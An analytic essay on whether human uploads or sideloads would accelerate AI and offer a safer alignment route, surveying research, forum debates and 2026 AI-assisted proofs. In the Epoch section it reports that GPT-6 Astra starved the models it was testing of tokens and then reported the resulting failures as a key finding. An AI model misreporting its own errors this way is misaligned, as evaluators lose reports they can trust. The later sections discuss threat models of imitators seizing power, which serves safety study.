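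Counting completed tasks doesn't measure how much sooner better models arrive, which METR tried to estimate at Anthropic. On clearly defined tasks, Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8, and METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. METR had no control group, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even so, this is the most direct evidence that AI workers are speeding up research, and the gain is much smaller than you would expect from the number of AI workers alone.

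Epoch AI tested agents on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and marked the results against the standard it expects of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October round, in which Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models.

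*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a second round in November that included newer models. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research tasks the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better work by people. That preference would be a problem for Shulman's teams of copies, which would have to judge one another's work.

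Agents do even worse on longer and vaguer projects. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, thousands of dollars to spend and six days. The researchers who had written those papers reviewed the agents' results and rejected both. The agents had proposed some impressive directions, but they dropped their most ambitious aims within a day based on poor data, and they finished with more than half the budget for model use unspent. Their own AI reviewers raised many of the faults the experts later found, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. Two papers are a tiny sample, the reviewers knew that AI had written the results, and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of their team are known for doubting explosive progress.

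Automation has reached research one task at a time, whereas the old forecasts imagined a worker who could do the whole job from the first day because the person it copied could. Epoch, for example, now partly automates chart-making in its daily work, and it had to drop basic chart-making from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. This gradual automation postpones the fall in wages that Hanson predicted, as long as people still have to combine the separate tasks.

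## Would uploads or sideloads lead on to AI beyond human level?

If copies of human minds speed up research, they could speed up AI research too. A team of uploaded engineers would still have human talents and limits, but they might design a machine without those limits. People argued that uploads would lead to stronger AI in this way long before language models could write a page of coherent text.

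### From uploads to AI

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) describes two transitions. First, emulations arrive and take over the research, and later they develop AI that can improve itself. Bostrom regards mature AI as the more powerful technology, which would give emulations a reason to develop it. Emulations might surpass humans only in speed and numbers, whereas an AI could more easily use all the available computing power for one better mind. AI would therefore make emulations obsolete, except as a way of preserving particular people. If AI came first, there might be only one transition.

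Bostrom expected the second transition to go quickly. In one of his examples, a project with a six-month lead runs its emulations at 100,000 times human speed, which gives them 50,000 years to think. At five times human speed, the most that present hardware would allow, the same lead would give them two and a half years.

Hanson expected emulations to arrive long before human-level AI built by other methods. For *The Age of Em*, he informally asked AI researchers how far their own specialities had come towards human-level ability in the previous 20 years. A typical answer was 5 to 10 per cent, which implies 200 to 400 years for the whole distance at a steady pace. He therefore thought emulations would run the economy for what would feel to them like a very long time. Their era might last only a year or two by the calendar, because an emulation that thinks a thousand times as fast as a human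 lives through 400 years in about five months. At five times human speed, the same 400 years would take 80 calendar years.

Brain research might also produce AI before anybody finished an upload. Neuromorphic AI borrows parts of the brain's design without copying a particular person. Bostrom predicts in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* that work on emulation would probably spill over into neuromorphic AI before it produced even a crude, distorted copy of a mind. An engineer can copy a useful circuit without understanding why it works. The brain's update rules, for example, are a learning algorithm, so a team that worked them out from neurons in dishes could try them in an artificial network years before anyone scanned a whole brain. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* treats this spillover as unavoidable because researchers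 would have to make partial emulations before a whole one, and AI researchers could use the partial ones.

Uploads could arrive gradually or suddenly. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a set of notes on Bostrom's book, says that the order in which scanning, hardware and modelling mature affects how much warning people get. If hardware comes last, the first emulations will be slow and few. If scanning or modelling comes last, cheap chips may already be available. If scanning and modelling matured soon, emulations would be scarce at the hardware costs estimated earlier, so they would add little to the number of people already working on AI.

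### The same steps for sideloads

Sideloads could lead to stronger AI by a shorter route. The table compares the two, using the earlier estimates of hardware and speed.

| | Uploads | Sideloads |
|---|---|---|
| What must be invented first | Faster brain scanning, and the rules by which synapses change | A supply of written reasoning, which developers now have for problems with checkable answers |
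| Hardware at the start | 10,000 to 40,000 H100s per copy, or roughly 2,000 copies on all the world's AI chips | A share of one server per copy, or tens of millions of copies |
| Speed | At most five times human speed | From slightly slower than a person to about eight times as fast on software tasks |
| Ease of modification | Low, because the developer has copied a mechanism without fully understanding it | High, because the developer can change the training data, add rewards and retrain |
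| What comes next | Emulated researchers invent AI, or brain research yields it sooner | Sideloads write training data for better models and help with AI research |

Sideloads are easier to modify than uploads, which matters most for getting past human level. Bostrom points out that we could know what a copied mind can do without knowing how it will respond to changes meant to make it smarter. Adding neurons to an emulation might make it better at mathematics or cause a seizure. A developer of sideloads can train several versions, test them all and copy the best one. Improving a sideload also takes much the same work as making it, whereas emulated researchers would still have to invent a different kind of AI.

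This supports the commenter's claim in the forum thread that amplified sideloads would be stronger than plain uploads. Kosoy replied that using sideloads to speed up progress might still take years, while an AI with its own general learning ability might advance abruptly. More copies of a mind that lacks some ingredient of intelligence will do more work without necessarily acquiring that ingredient.

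Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, holds an extreme version of Kosoy's position. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that language models lack a fairly simple core of intelligence that the human brain has. His evidence is that one brain design, specified by a rather small genome, was enough to invent farming, computers and rockets. He expects somebody to discover a comparable algorithm, which could be trained and run at human level on about one gaming graphics card. Going from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take no more than 30 person-years of research. In AI 2027, the same progress with language models takes millions of person-years. Byrnes's argument is a good reason to think better learning algorithms exist, but his figures for hardware and labour are guesses based on his own theory of the brain.

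### Can an imitator keep learning?

Byrnes thinks imitation can't supply a person's ability to keep learning for months and years. In 2025 he argued about this on LessWrong with Cole Wyeth, who had proposed building advanced AI by imitating people very faithfully.

Byrnes accepted that imitation can capture what somebody can do at one moment, but doubted that it can capture how they improve. In his example, a developer trains AlphaZero at chess until its rating reaches 2,500, about grandmaster level, and saves a copy at every stage. The developer then trains a language model on this record, freezes the model's parameters and has it continue the trend to 3,500, far above any human. Byrnes was sure this would fail, because AlphaZero improves by playing millions of games and adjusting its parameters, which a frozen model can't do. He thought a scientist moves slowly from confusion to understanding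 by the same kind of process.

Gwern objected that a language model could carry out AlphaZero's method in text. A Go board has 361 points, so listing each point and a value for it takes about 722 tokens. From one position, the model could write out the 14 most promising moves and the 14 best replies to each:

1 + 14 + 14 × 14 = 211 positions ≈ 152,000 tokens

That fits in a 200,000-token context window. The model could use the later positions to improve its estimate of the first. But Gwern's scheme then updates the model's parameters to predict the better estimate, so it doesn't show that a frozen model could keep improving.

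Wyeth answered that people learn, so a good enough imitation of a person must learn too. He first agreed with Byrnes's chess prediction, then said a future imitator could succeed if it could play about as many games as AlphaZero. Byrnes replied that something has to change the imitator's parameters as it works, and that if those changes come from rewarding success, the system is no longer a pure imitator.

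Wyeth instead had in mind that a developer would start with a strong algorithm for learning on the job, then use imitation to adjust it until the system learned as a person does. Byrnes agreed that this could work in principle if the developer already had a family of learning algorithms that included the human one. This narrows their disagreement a good deal, but the hardest part is writing down such a family. Nobody knows how to do that, and Byrnes expects that it would require reverse-engineering the brain.

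Byrnes said that if the approach did work, a developer could run a million copies of one person at 100 times human speed. Wyeth doubted that a copy would remain faithful to the original through a thousand years of thought, since no human has lived that long and it isn't clear what the right behaviour would be.

Byrnes proposed a sharper test in the discussion of a later post, *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. A language model would be trained on text with all linear algebra removed, then given several textbooks on the subject in its context window. Byrnes predicts that the model couldn't solve hard problems that go beyond the books. Understanding an eigenvector requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. A language model passes each token through a fixed sequence of layers, 96 in GPT-3, then starts again from the first layer for the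 next token. In Byrnes's view, it would have to work out the whole subject again for each token. A human student's brain changes as she reads, so a page that made no sense to her in the first week makes sense a month later.

A critic replied that the model could write its own explanations. Once it had worked out a clear explanation of matrices, its early layers could process that explanation quickly at later tokens, leaving the remaining layers free for harder ideas. Byrnes answered that such notes would only add to the textbook, and that no textbook could explain eigenvectors to the model within one pass.

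Nobody had run this experiment, so the dispute rests on indirect evidence. Reasoning models already use written working to solve problems they can't solve in one pass, which favours the critic. But the critic conceded that current models are bad at this kind of learning, and that improving it might need new algorithms. Other commenters pointed to work by the company Sakana AI, which trains a second network to turn a document directly into a small parameter update for a language model. Byrnes didn't think this was the open-ended learning he meant.

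### Going beyond the teacher

An imitator can outperform the people it copies even if it learns nothing after training. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues showed this at chess in *Transcendence* (2024). They trained small models to predict the moves of online players rated below a chosen limit. Models trained on players rated up to 1,000 or up to 1,300 played at about 1,500 when they nearly always chose the move they gave the highest probability. A player rated 500 points above an opponent can expect to score about 95 per cent.

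Suppose that 40 out of 100 players find the best move in a position, and the other 60 split evenly between six worse ones. A model that imitates the players faithfully plays the best move 40 per cent of the time, while one that always picks the most popular move plays it every time. Picking the most popular move removes mistakes that vary from player to player, but if 60 of the players make the same mistake, the model makes it every time. The method also stopped helping when the training games came from players rated up to 1,500, whose play varied less. A rating of 1,500 is ordinary for an amateur and a thousand points below a grandmaster's.

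Training by reward can go further, but in 2025 researchers disagreed about whether it gives a language model new abilities or makes it use its existing ones more reliably. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al.) compared models before and after such training. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the original models solved more when given hundreds. A model that solves a problem on 1 per cent of its attempts has about a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256. If reward training makes the model switch to an approach that never works on that problem, the chance falls to zero, even if the model gets much better at most other problems.

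Liu and colleagues at Nvidia got a different result in *ProRL* (2025) when they trained a small model for longer and on a wider range of tasks. The trained model solved some puzzles that the original model failed however many times it tried. The two findings are compatible, since short training mostly made familiar solutions more reliable, while longer training on suitable tasks sometimes produced new ones.

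The distinction matters less for long pieces of work, because a model must be reliable to finish them at all. If a proof has 1,000 steps and a model gets each one right 90 per cent of the time, its chance of a correct proof is about 1 in 10<sup>46</sup>. At 99.9 per cent per step, the chance is 37 per cent. A program that checks every step helps even more, because the model can retry each failed step. At 90 per cent reliability, the model needs an average of 1.1 attempts per step, although the checker can't determine whether a valid step brings the proof closer to completion.

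### The mathematical results of 2026

In 2026, language models helped settle problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades or longer. In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when one set of polynomial formulas can reverse another. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, he thanked the mathematician Akhil Mathew for suggesting the problem.

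In August a team of Claude agents set out to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic reports that they finished in 11 days. People occasionally commented on priorities, but wrote no mathematics and no Lean beyond a one-line statement of the goal. The theorem was already proved, so the achievement was organising and checking an enormous argument. The project is also relevant to Byrnes's worry about learning, because the agents could build on one another's written results for 11 days, and a later agent could use a proved theorem without working through its proof again. But the ideas were old, so the project didn't require anything as hard as learning linear algebra from scratch.

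In September, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Its model used an approach that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed, according to Scientific American. On November 20, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*).

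The same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, tightly limits how far the number of primes up to any point can differ from a standard estimate. Anthropic had reported in August that Claude could not resolve it, although the attempt had produced a smaller new result about the zeta function, which is the function the hypothesis concerns.

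The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies it and explains the checks:

1. The statement to be proved was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.
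4. Several independent programs checked the proof itself.

People contributed very different amounts to these results. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis for months, while most of the 377 results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt each. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. So the Riemann proof shows what an expert and a model can do together, and OpenAI's October results are better evidence of what models can do with little guidance.

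In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis to illustrate how a solution can stay hidden for years even when the problem is famous and carries a million-dollar prize. At most seventeen months later, a proof was found with the kind of AI he expects to reach a dead end. This counts against a low estimate of language models, but it doesn't refute Byrnes, who expects them to be strong with ideas that are already in their training data and weak at building on ideas that aren't. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's observation that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

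These results drew on both imitation and reward. Claude and OpenAI's models first learned to predict human text, which gave them the definitions, theorems and methods that they combined. It is hard to see how reward alone could have led a model to rediscover 50 years of number theory. But training on imitation alone does not favor valid proofs over merely plausible ones, and a plausible proof of a famous conjecture is usually wrong. Reward during training made the models more reliable, and Lean caught errors during the work. None of these results came with a test that removed imitation, reward or Lean separately, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

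### What happened to the imitation plateau?

The plateau Kosoy described, with imitators near human level, widespread automation and little progress beyond that, hasn't happened. Pure imitators such as GPT-3 were well below human level at most jobs, and developers began to train models with rewards for checked answers as well before imitation alone could close the gap. AI then passed human level very unevenly. By November 2026 it had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, but in Epoch AI's tests that month no model met the standard expected of an employee on any task.

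AI has passed human level mostly at tasks where a wrong answer is easy to detect, such as chess, Go and now finding many kinds of proof. Models still do worse than good researchers at choosing questions, judging their own work and keeping a vague project on course. People chose the Jacobian conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis as targets. Mathematicians still have to work out why the Riemann proof works, since written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. According to *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, humans also remain ahead at learning over a lifetime.

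A plateau might still exist in those areas, but the evidence suggests slower progress rather than none. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks between March and October. Kosoy was right that imitation would be an easier starting point than learning everything from reward. She was also right to suspect that imitators lacked something, since developers had to add reward training, but they added it sooner than she expected.

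The commenter was closer on timing, having expected amplification to take imitators past human level soon after they became useful. But much of the improvement the commenter expected from better datasets came from automatic checking instead. Nobody can yet compare amplified sideloads with uploads directly. In mathematics, the claim that sideloads would be stronger looks plausible, because an upload of Alpöge would have had only his abilities, and he needed Claude's suggestion.

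Hanson expected uploads to arrive before AI, but AI is arriving first. It is proving theorems that people had failed to prove for more than a century, while the most advanced attempt at a whole-brain upload is a model of a fruit fly that can't learn. Bostrom thought it fairly likely that AI would come first even if emulation research advanced quickly, because partial emulations might make neuromorphic AI possible. But today's language models were developed with almost no help from brain scans. AI is now more likely to help build the first human upload than the other way round. It could start with the billions of hours of work needed to correct a map of the brain's wiring.

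## Would minds copied from humans be a safer route?

Some people want copied minds for safety, even if other kinds of AI arrive sooner and cost less. An AI that outperforms people is dangerous if it pursues aims its makers didn't intend. Preventing that is called alignment, and nobody has a reliable way to do it. A copy of a decent person would start with that person's values, so its makers wouldn't have to spell out what people care about and train an unfamiliar kind of mind to care about it too.

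Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) reports on a meeting of about thirty researchers in Oxfordshire who considered this idea. The organisers thought it could work only if AGI was not extremely close and a concerted effort could greatly speed up emulation without creating new dangers.

A more specific hope is to copy trusted safety researchers and run them fast. An ordinary AI might do the same research sooner and more cheaply, but people would first have to trust it to do the work honestly, which is close to the problem they want it to solve.

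### A plan for uploads before 2040

At the workshop David Dalrymple, who goes by davidad online, presented what he called the first concrete plan he had seen that might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. He discussed it with Anders Sandberg, Lisa Thiergart and the LessWrong user jacobjacob in a written dialogue, *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*

The plan starts from an argument about what a scan can leave out. People react quickly, so their neurons must respond faster still, too fast for chemicals to spread much further than the tiny gap at a synapse. Everything else in fast thinking must be electrical, and in brain tissue voltages exist only across cell membranes. A scan therefore needs to capture synapses and membranes. But their shapes are not enough, because proteins in the membrane control how a neuron responds, and davidad thought at least dozens of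 kinds mattered. His plan has roughly four steps:

1. Grow organoids, which are small pieces of human brain tissue, and record their neurons firing.
2. Preserve and slice the same tissue, expand it in gel, label the proteins and photograph it.
3. Train a model to predict the recorded activity from the photographs.
4. Scan a whole human brain in the same way and use the trained model to set up the emulation.

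davidad put the chance that membrane proteins would block the plan at about 70 per cent, since nobody had shown how to label enough kinds at once. Another participant worried more about what happens when a simulation disagrees with living tissue. The fault could lie in the program, the scan or the recording, or in something nobody thought to measure, and a model with so many adjustable numbers can fit the data well and still be wrong.

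The plan is also very expensive. A brain of 1,400 cubic centimetres, stretched 11-fold in each direction, fills

0.0014 × 11<sup>3</sup> ≈ 1.9 cubic metres

One microscope of the kind davidad had in mind would need about 6 million years to photograph that. Finishing in ten years would take 600,000 microscopes, which at $200,000 each would cost $120 billion. The much lower estimate given earlier, 16,000 machine-years, assumes a faster microscope that doesn't exist yet.

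X-rays from a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator, could cut the equipment cost to about $3 billion if engineers made the imaging ten times faster. But X-rays can distinguish very few protein labels. To get around this, davidad proposed labeling proteins only in samples from each brain area, learning how they relate to the shapes of cells and synapses, and using those shapes to infer the proteins everywhere else. Synapse size predicts synapse strength in one part of the mouse cortex, which is mildly encouraging, but he would need to infer other properties too.

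In the comments on the dialogue, davidad said that uploads made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories. One commenter suggested that a copy of a mathematics olympiad medallist, made at the door of the exam room, might still do well because most of the learning had already happened. Another replied that a physicist copied in this way couldn't develop a new theory, which takes months of building one idea on another. Safety research is more like the physicist's work than the exam. Many short-lived copies might still manage it if they could split the research into small, separate tasks, but davidad was unsure about that. He had stopped pursuing uploading partly because he didn't think it would save the world even if it worked fully.

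Commenters also disagreed about what extra time would achieve. One thought that today's safety researchers could solve alignment in a hundred years if a solution exists. Another expected them to settle on a plausible but wrong answer and get everybody killed. Speed alone isn't enough, because a fast team still needs a way to discover its mistakes.

### Alignment as uploading with more steps

Cole Wyeth's 2025 proposal, which he defended against Byrnes, aims for much the same result without a brain scan. In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, he makes two main claims, each with a weak and a strong version. The first is that an emulation would care about the person it copies, at least a little in the weak version and almost perfectly in the strong one. The second is that a smarter agent aligned with a particular person almost has to contain an emulation of that person, and in the strong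 version, perfect alignment is impossible without one.

Suppose an AI tries to do what its owner wants. In unfamiliar situations it has to predict her wishes, so it keeps improving its model of her and consults that model when it acts. Wyeth expects the model to become so detailed that the AI is, in effect, running an emulation of her. Until then it is a partial upload, and it has to accept correction because it still misunderstands her.

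Wyeth is confident that an emulation would care at least a little about its original, but thinks near-perfect alignment is possible for only some people. His second claim is harder to accept. A good lawyer can serve a client for years without being able to reproduce the client's mind, and even Wyeth grants that an AI needn't know details such as how its owner bends her wrist when she flosses. A detailed model doesn't guarantee loyalty either, since a swindler may understand his victim very well. The AI has to use the model to decide what to do, and getting it to do so reliably is a large part of the alignment problem.

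Wyeth would build such a copy by training an imitator on a person's actions and on recordings from the brain and body. At first the recordings would be so recent that the imitator could almost read each decision off them. They would then get steadily older, so the imitator would have to work out more of the thinking itself. It would also need a record of everything relevant that the person perceives, or it would have to predict the outside world as well. Kosoy made a similar point about training on a brain's inputs and outputs. Wyeth insists on starting from scratch instead of adapting a large language model, which might already be smarter than the person and behave differently in new situations. His safety case therefore doesn't cover today's sideloads.

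### Would an imitator try to take over?

Wyeth's proposal draws on an argument by Cohen and Hutter in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they had it. An AI that took control and let everyone die would be a terrible imitation of a person. Training pushes an imitator towards behaving like a person, so a very capable imitator should be less likely to do this than a poor one.

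One objection is that predicting a person well may require choosing what to think about next. The part of the program that makes those choices might aim for accurate predictions, and work out that controlling all the world's computers would improve them. Cohen and Hutter answer that, in this part's experience, its choices have only ever affected a calculation inside the computer. The simplest explanation is that they affect nothing else, so it has no reason to try to influence the outside world. This is a good reply if neural networks favour simple explanations as strongly as the argument requires.

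Wyeth is less confident about large networks. He takes seriously a related objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares an imitator to an alien actress playing a human. Predicting a person can be much harder than behaving like one, because a program has to estimate how likely each action is instead of just producing one plausible action at a time. Training for prediction might therefore produce something smarter than the person, with aims of its own. Wyeth suggests using the brain recordings to make prediction easier. If they almost determine the next action, predicting it takes little more work than simulating the person, and a smarter mind has no advantage.

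Another weakness of Cohen and Hutter's appeal to history is that no human has ever had a million copies working at a hundred times normal speed, so history can't show what someone in that position would do. A faithful imitator would do whatever the person would have done, which might include seizing power. The argument is most convincing for a few copies doing ordinary jobs.

Imitation also limits a model's ability. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) acknowledges that imitation has many of the same safety benefits as its own proposal, which is to have a model predict what people would produce under chosen conditions. But it finds no reason to expect a pure imitator to surpass the people it copies. The chess models described earlier are a limited exception.

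### What if the copy changes?

In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, djbinder suggests that uploading somebody might produce a person who is effectively drunk or insane, and compares slightly wrong update rules to a long course of drugs. A participant in the davidad dialogue was more hopeful, because people know the signs of a disturbed human mind and researchers could check whether an emulation's responses had the same causes as a living brain's. These methods would probably catch gross errors, but they would be much less useful against a slow change in judgment that took months to appear.

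Developers may also use machine learning to fill gaps in their knowledge of the brain. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* warns that this could produce a mind that seems human for 30 seconds but gradually becomes alien, because it learns by rules that no human brain follows. Finding a learning rule that makes the emulation work is easier than finding the one a human brain uses.

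The same problem affects imitators that keep learning. Byrnes describes an agent that learns Pac-Man by imitating players who are kind to the ghosts. If its developer then rewards it for points, it will soon stop being kind. Cohen and Hutter's argument covers the agent only until the rewards begin. The argument would still apply under Wyeth's plan to use imitation throughout, but that plan needs the human learning algorithm, which nobody has yet written down.

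Even perfect learning rules wouldn't keep a person's values fixed. Wyeth expects an emulation to drift from the person it copies unless it keeps studying that person. When a reader objected that people's values change a lot in ten years, Wyeth answered that we usually approve of the changes. The reader suspected that we approve mainly because we judge the new values by those same values.

Power might change a copy more than time would. Another reader argued that large differences in power have led to abuse throughout history, and that uploading would allow larger differences than ever. Wyeth proposes copying many people, choosing the first ones carefully and relying on them to restrain one another, as people do now. This is more reassuring than trusting one person, but it works only if no group of copies gets far ahead of the rest.

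Competition makes that harder. A company that uses only faithful copies of people will probably lose to a rival that builds minds able to hold a million items in working memory, compared with about seven for a person. Safety researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the performance a developer gives up to make a system safer, and Wyeth thinks this tax may grow for human copies as AI improves. He hopes that regulation or a pause would hold the rival back, or that emulations would learn to improve themselves safely. At the costs given earlier, emulations couldn't compete without such restrictions. Sideloads could compete on price, but some of the training that has made them more useful also makes them less like people.

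### Could brain research make AI more dangerous?

A project might also fail to produce an upload and still help others build dangerous AI. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* describes complete success as very valuable, but getting between 5 and 95 per cent of the way there as quite bad, because partial emulations could help AI development, as described earlier. One company, Flourish, already has $500 million, and a neuroscientist there has spoken of discovering the brain's "core algorithm". It would be hard to maintain secrecy in a project that needed so many people for so many years.

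Byrnes agrees about projects that aim at a whole emulation, but in the comments on the post he defends some brain mapping. He distinguishes the cortex, which he thinks runs one fairly uniform learning algorithm, from the regions that produce innate drives such as loneliness and compassion. Understanding the cortex would help people build AGI, and knowing how the drives work might help them make it kind. The drives depend on a few thousand groups of neurons, and scientists characterise about ten a year, so characterising them all would take centuries at the present pace. A wiring map could help scientists choose which groups to study first. The post's author replied that funders have a poor record of telling helpful research from harmful research.

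The size of the danger is uncertain. djbinder estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring AGI forward by only about a day. The post's author accepts that AI research has drawn little on neuroscience so far, but expects this to change if emulation gets close to working.

### Too late and too expensive?

djbinder's overall conclusion is that emulations would probably arrive after AGI and cost too much to help during the transition to more powerful AI. They would have to offer something that cheaper AI couldn't, and djbinder considers three possibilities:

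- **Copying trusted people.** Ordinary human researchers would do the same work for far less money. djbinder also doubts that an emulation would be more trustworthy than an AI, because developers can test language models extensively and examine their internal states. Developers could examine an emulation too, though they might find it harder to interpret.
- **Making an emulation smarter.** Small chemical changes already alter personality, so a large increase in intelligence might do so too. Everyone else would also have to stop improving ordinary AI while this work went on.
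- **Studying an emulation to learn what people value.** Researchers can interview living people, and language models have already learned a great deal about human values from text.

This leaves one main scenario in which emulations matter. Governments agree to a moratorium on further AI development, and it lasts long enough for someone to build emulations and use them to reduce the danger. djbinder tries to work out how much it would help to spend $100 million on emulation before AGI. Suppose the moratorium has a chance *h* of collapsing each month, emulations take *T* months to build, and the earlier spending saves Δ months. The spending makes a difference only if the moratorium collapses during the months saved, which has a probability of about

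*h*Δe<sup>−*hT*</sup>

This is highest when *h* = 1/*T*. With 12 months to build and 0.3 months saved, it comes to

0.3 / (2.718 × 12) ≈ 0.9%

djbinder lowers this to 0.3 per cent because the timing is unlikely to be ideal. The remaining inputs are a 10 per cent chance that emulations are useful in principle, a 10 per cent chance that politics then permits a moratorium, and a reduction of 10 percentage points in the risk of catastrophe if emulations arrive in time:

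0.3% × 10% × 10% × 10% = 3 in a million

All three 10 per cent figures are guesses, and so are the 0.3 months and the discount for timing. Raising the chances of usefulness and of a moratorium to 30 per cent each would make the result nine times as high. The calculation also measures only the benefit of starting early. If a moratorium lasted for decades, early spending would make almost no difference even if emulations were valuable, because the emulations would arrive in time without it.

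### What would it do to the people copied?

Every practical scanning method destroys the brain, so the first volunteers would die in the hope that a copy would carry on. Commenters on davidad's plan compared them to astronauts and mountaineers, and one said he would volunteer if he had only weeks to live. A critic answered that an astronaut expects to come home, but an upload might wake up with a damaged mind and very little to see or feel.

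The copies could suffer too. At the Foresight Institute workshop, the philosopher Robert Long called emulations an easy case for AI welfare, since they would be similar enough to humans to count as conscious beings whose interests matter. Early versions would probably be faulty, so testing them might mean creating people in distress and then switching them off. Distilling an emulation might mean putting it through years of experience. An owner could also mistreat copies on a private server without anyone finding out.

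Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* that developers must avoid both creating AI that threatens humanity and mistreating AI that deserves moral consideration. These duties conflict for emulations. Pausing, editing or deleting a copy is a useful safeguard if it becomes dangerous, but doing the same to a person without consent would be a serious wrong. It is less clear what anyone owes a sideload, because nobody knows whether a language model that imitates suffering feels anything.
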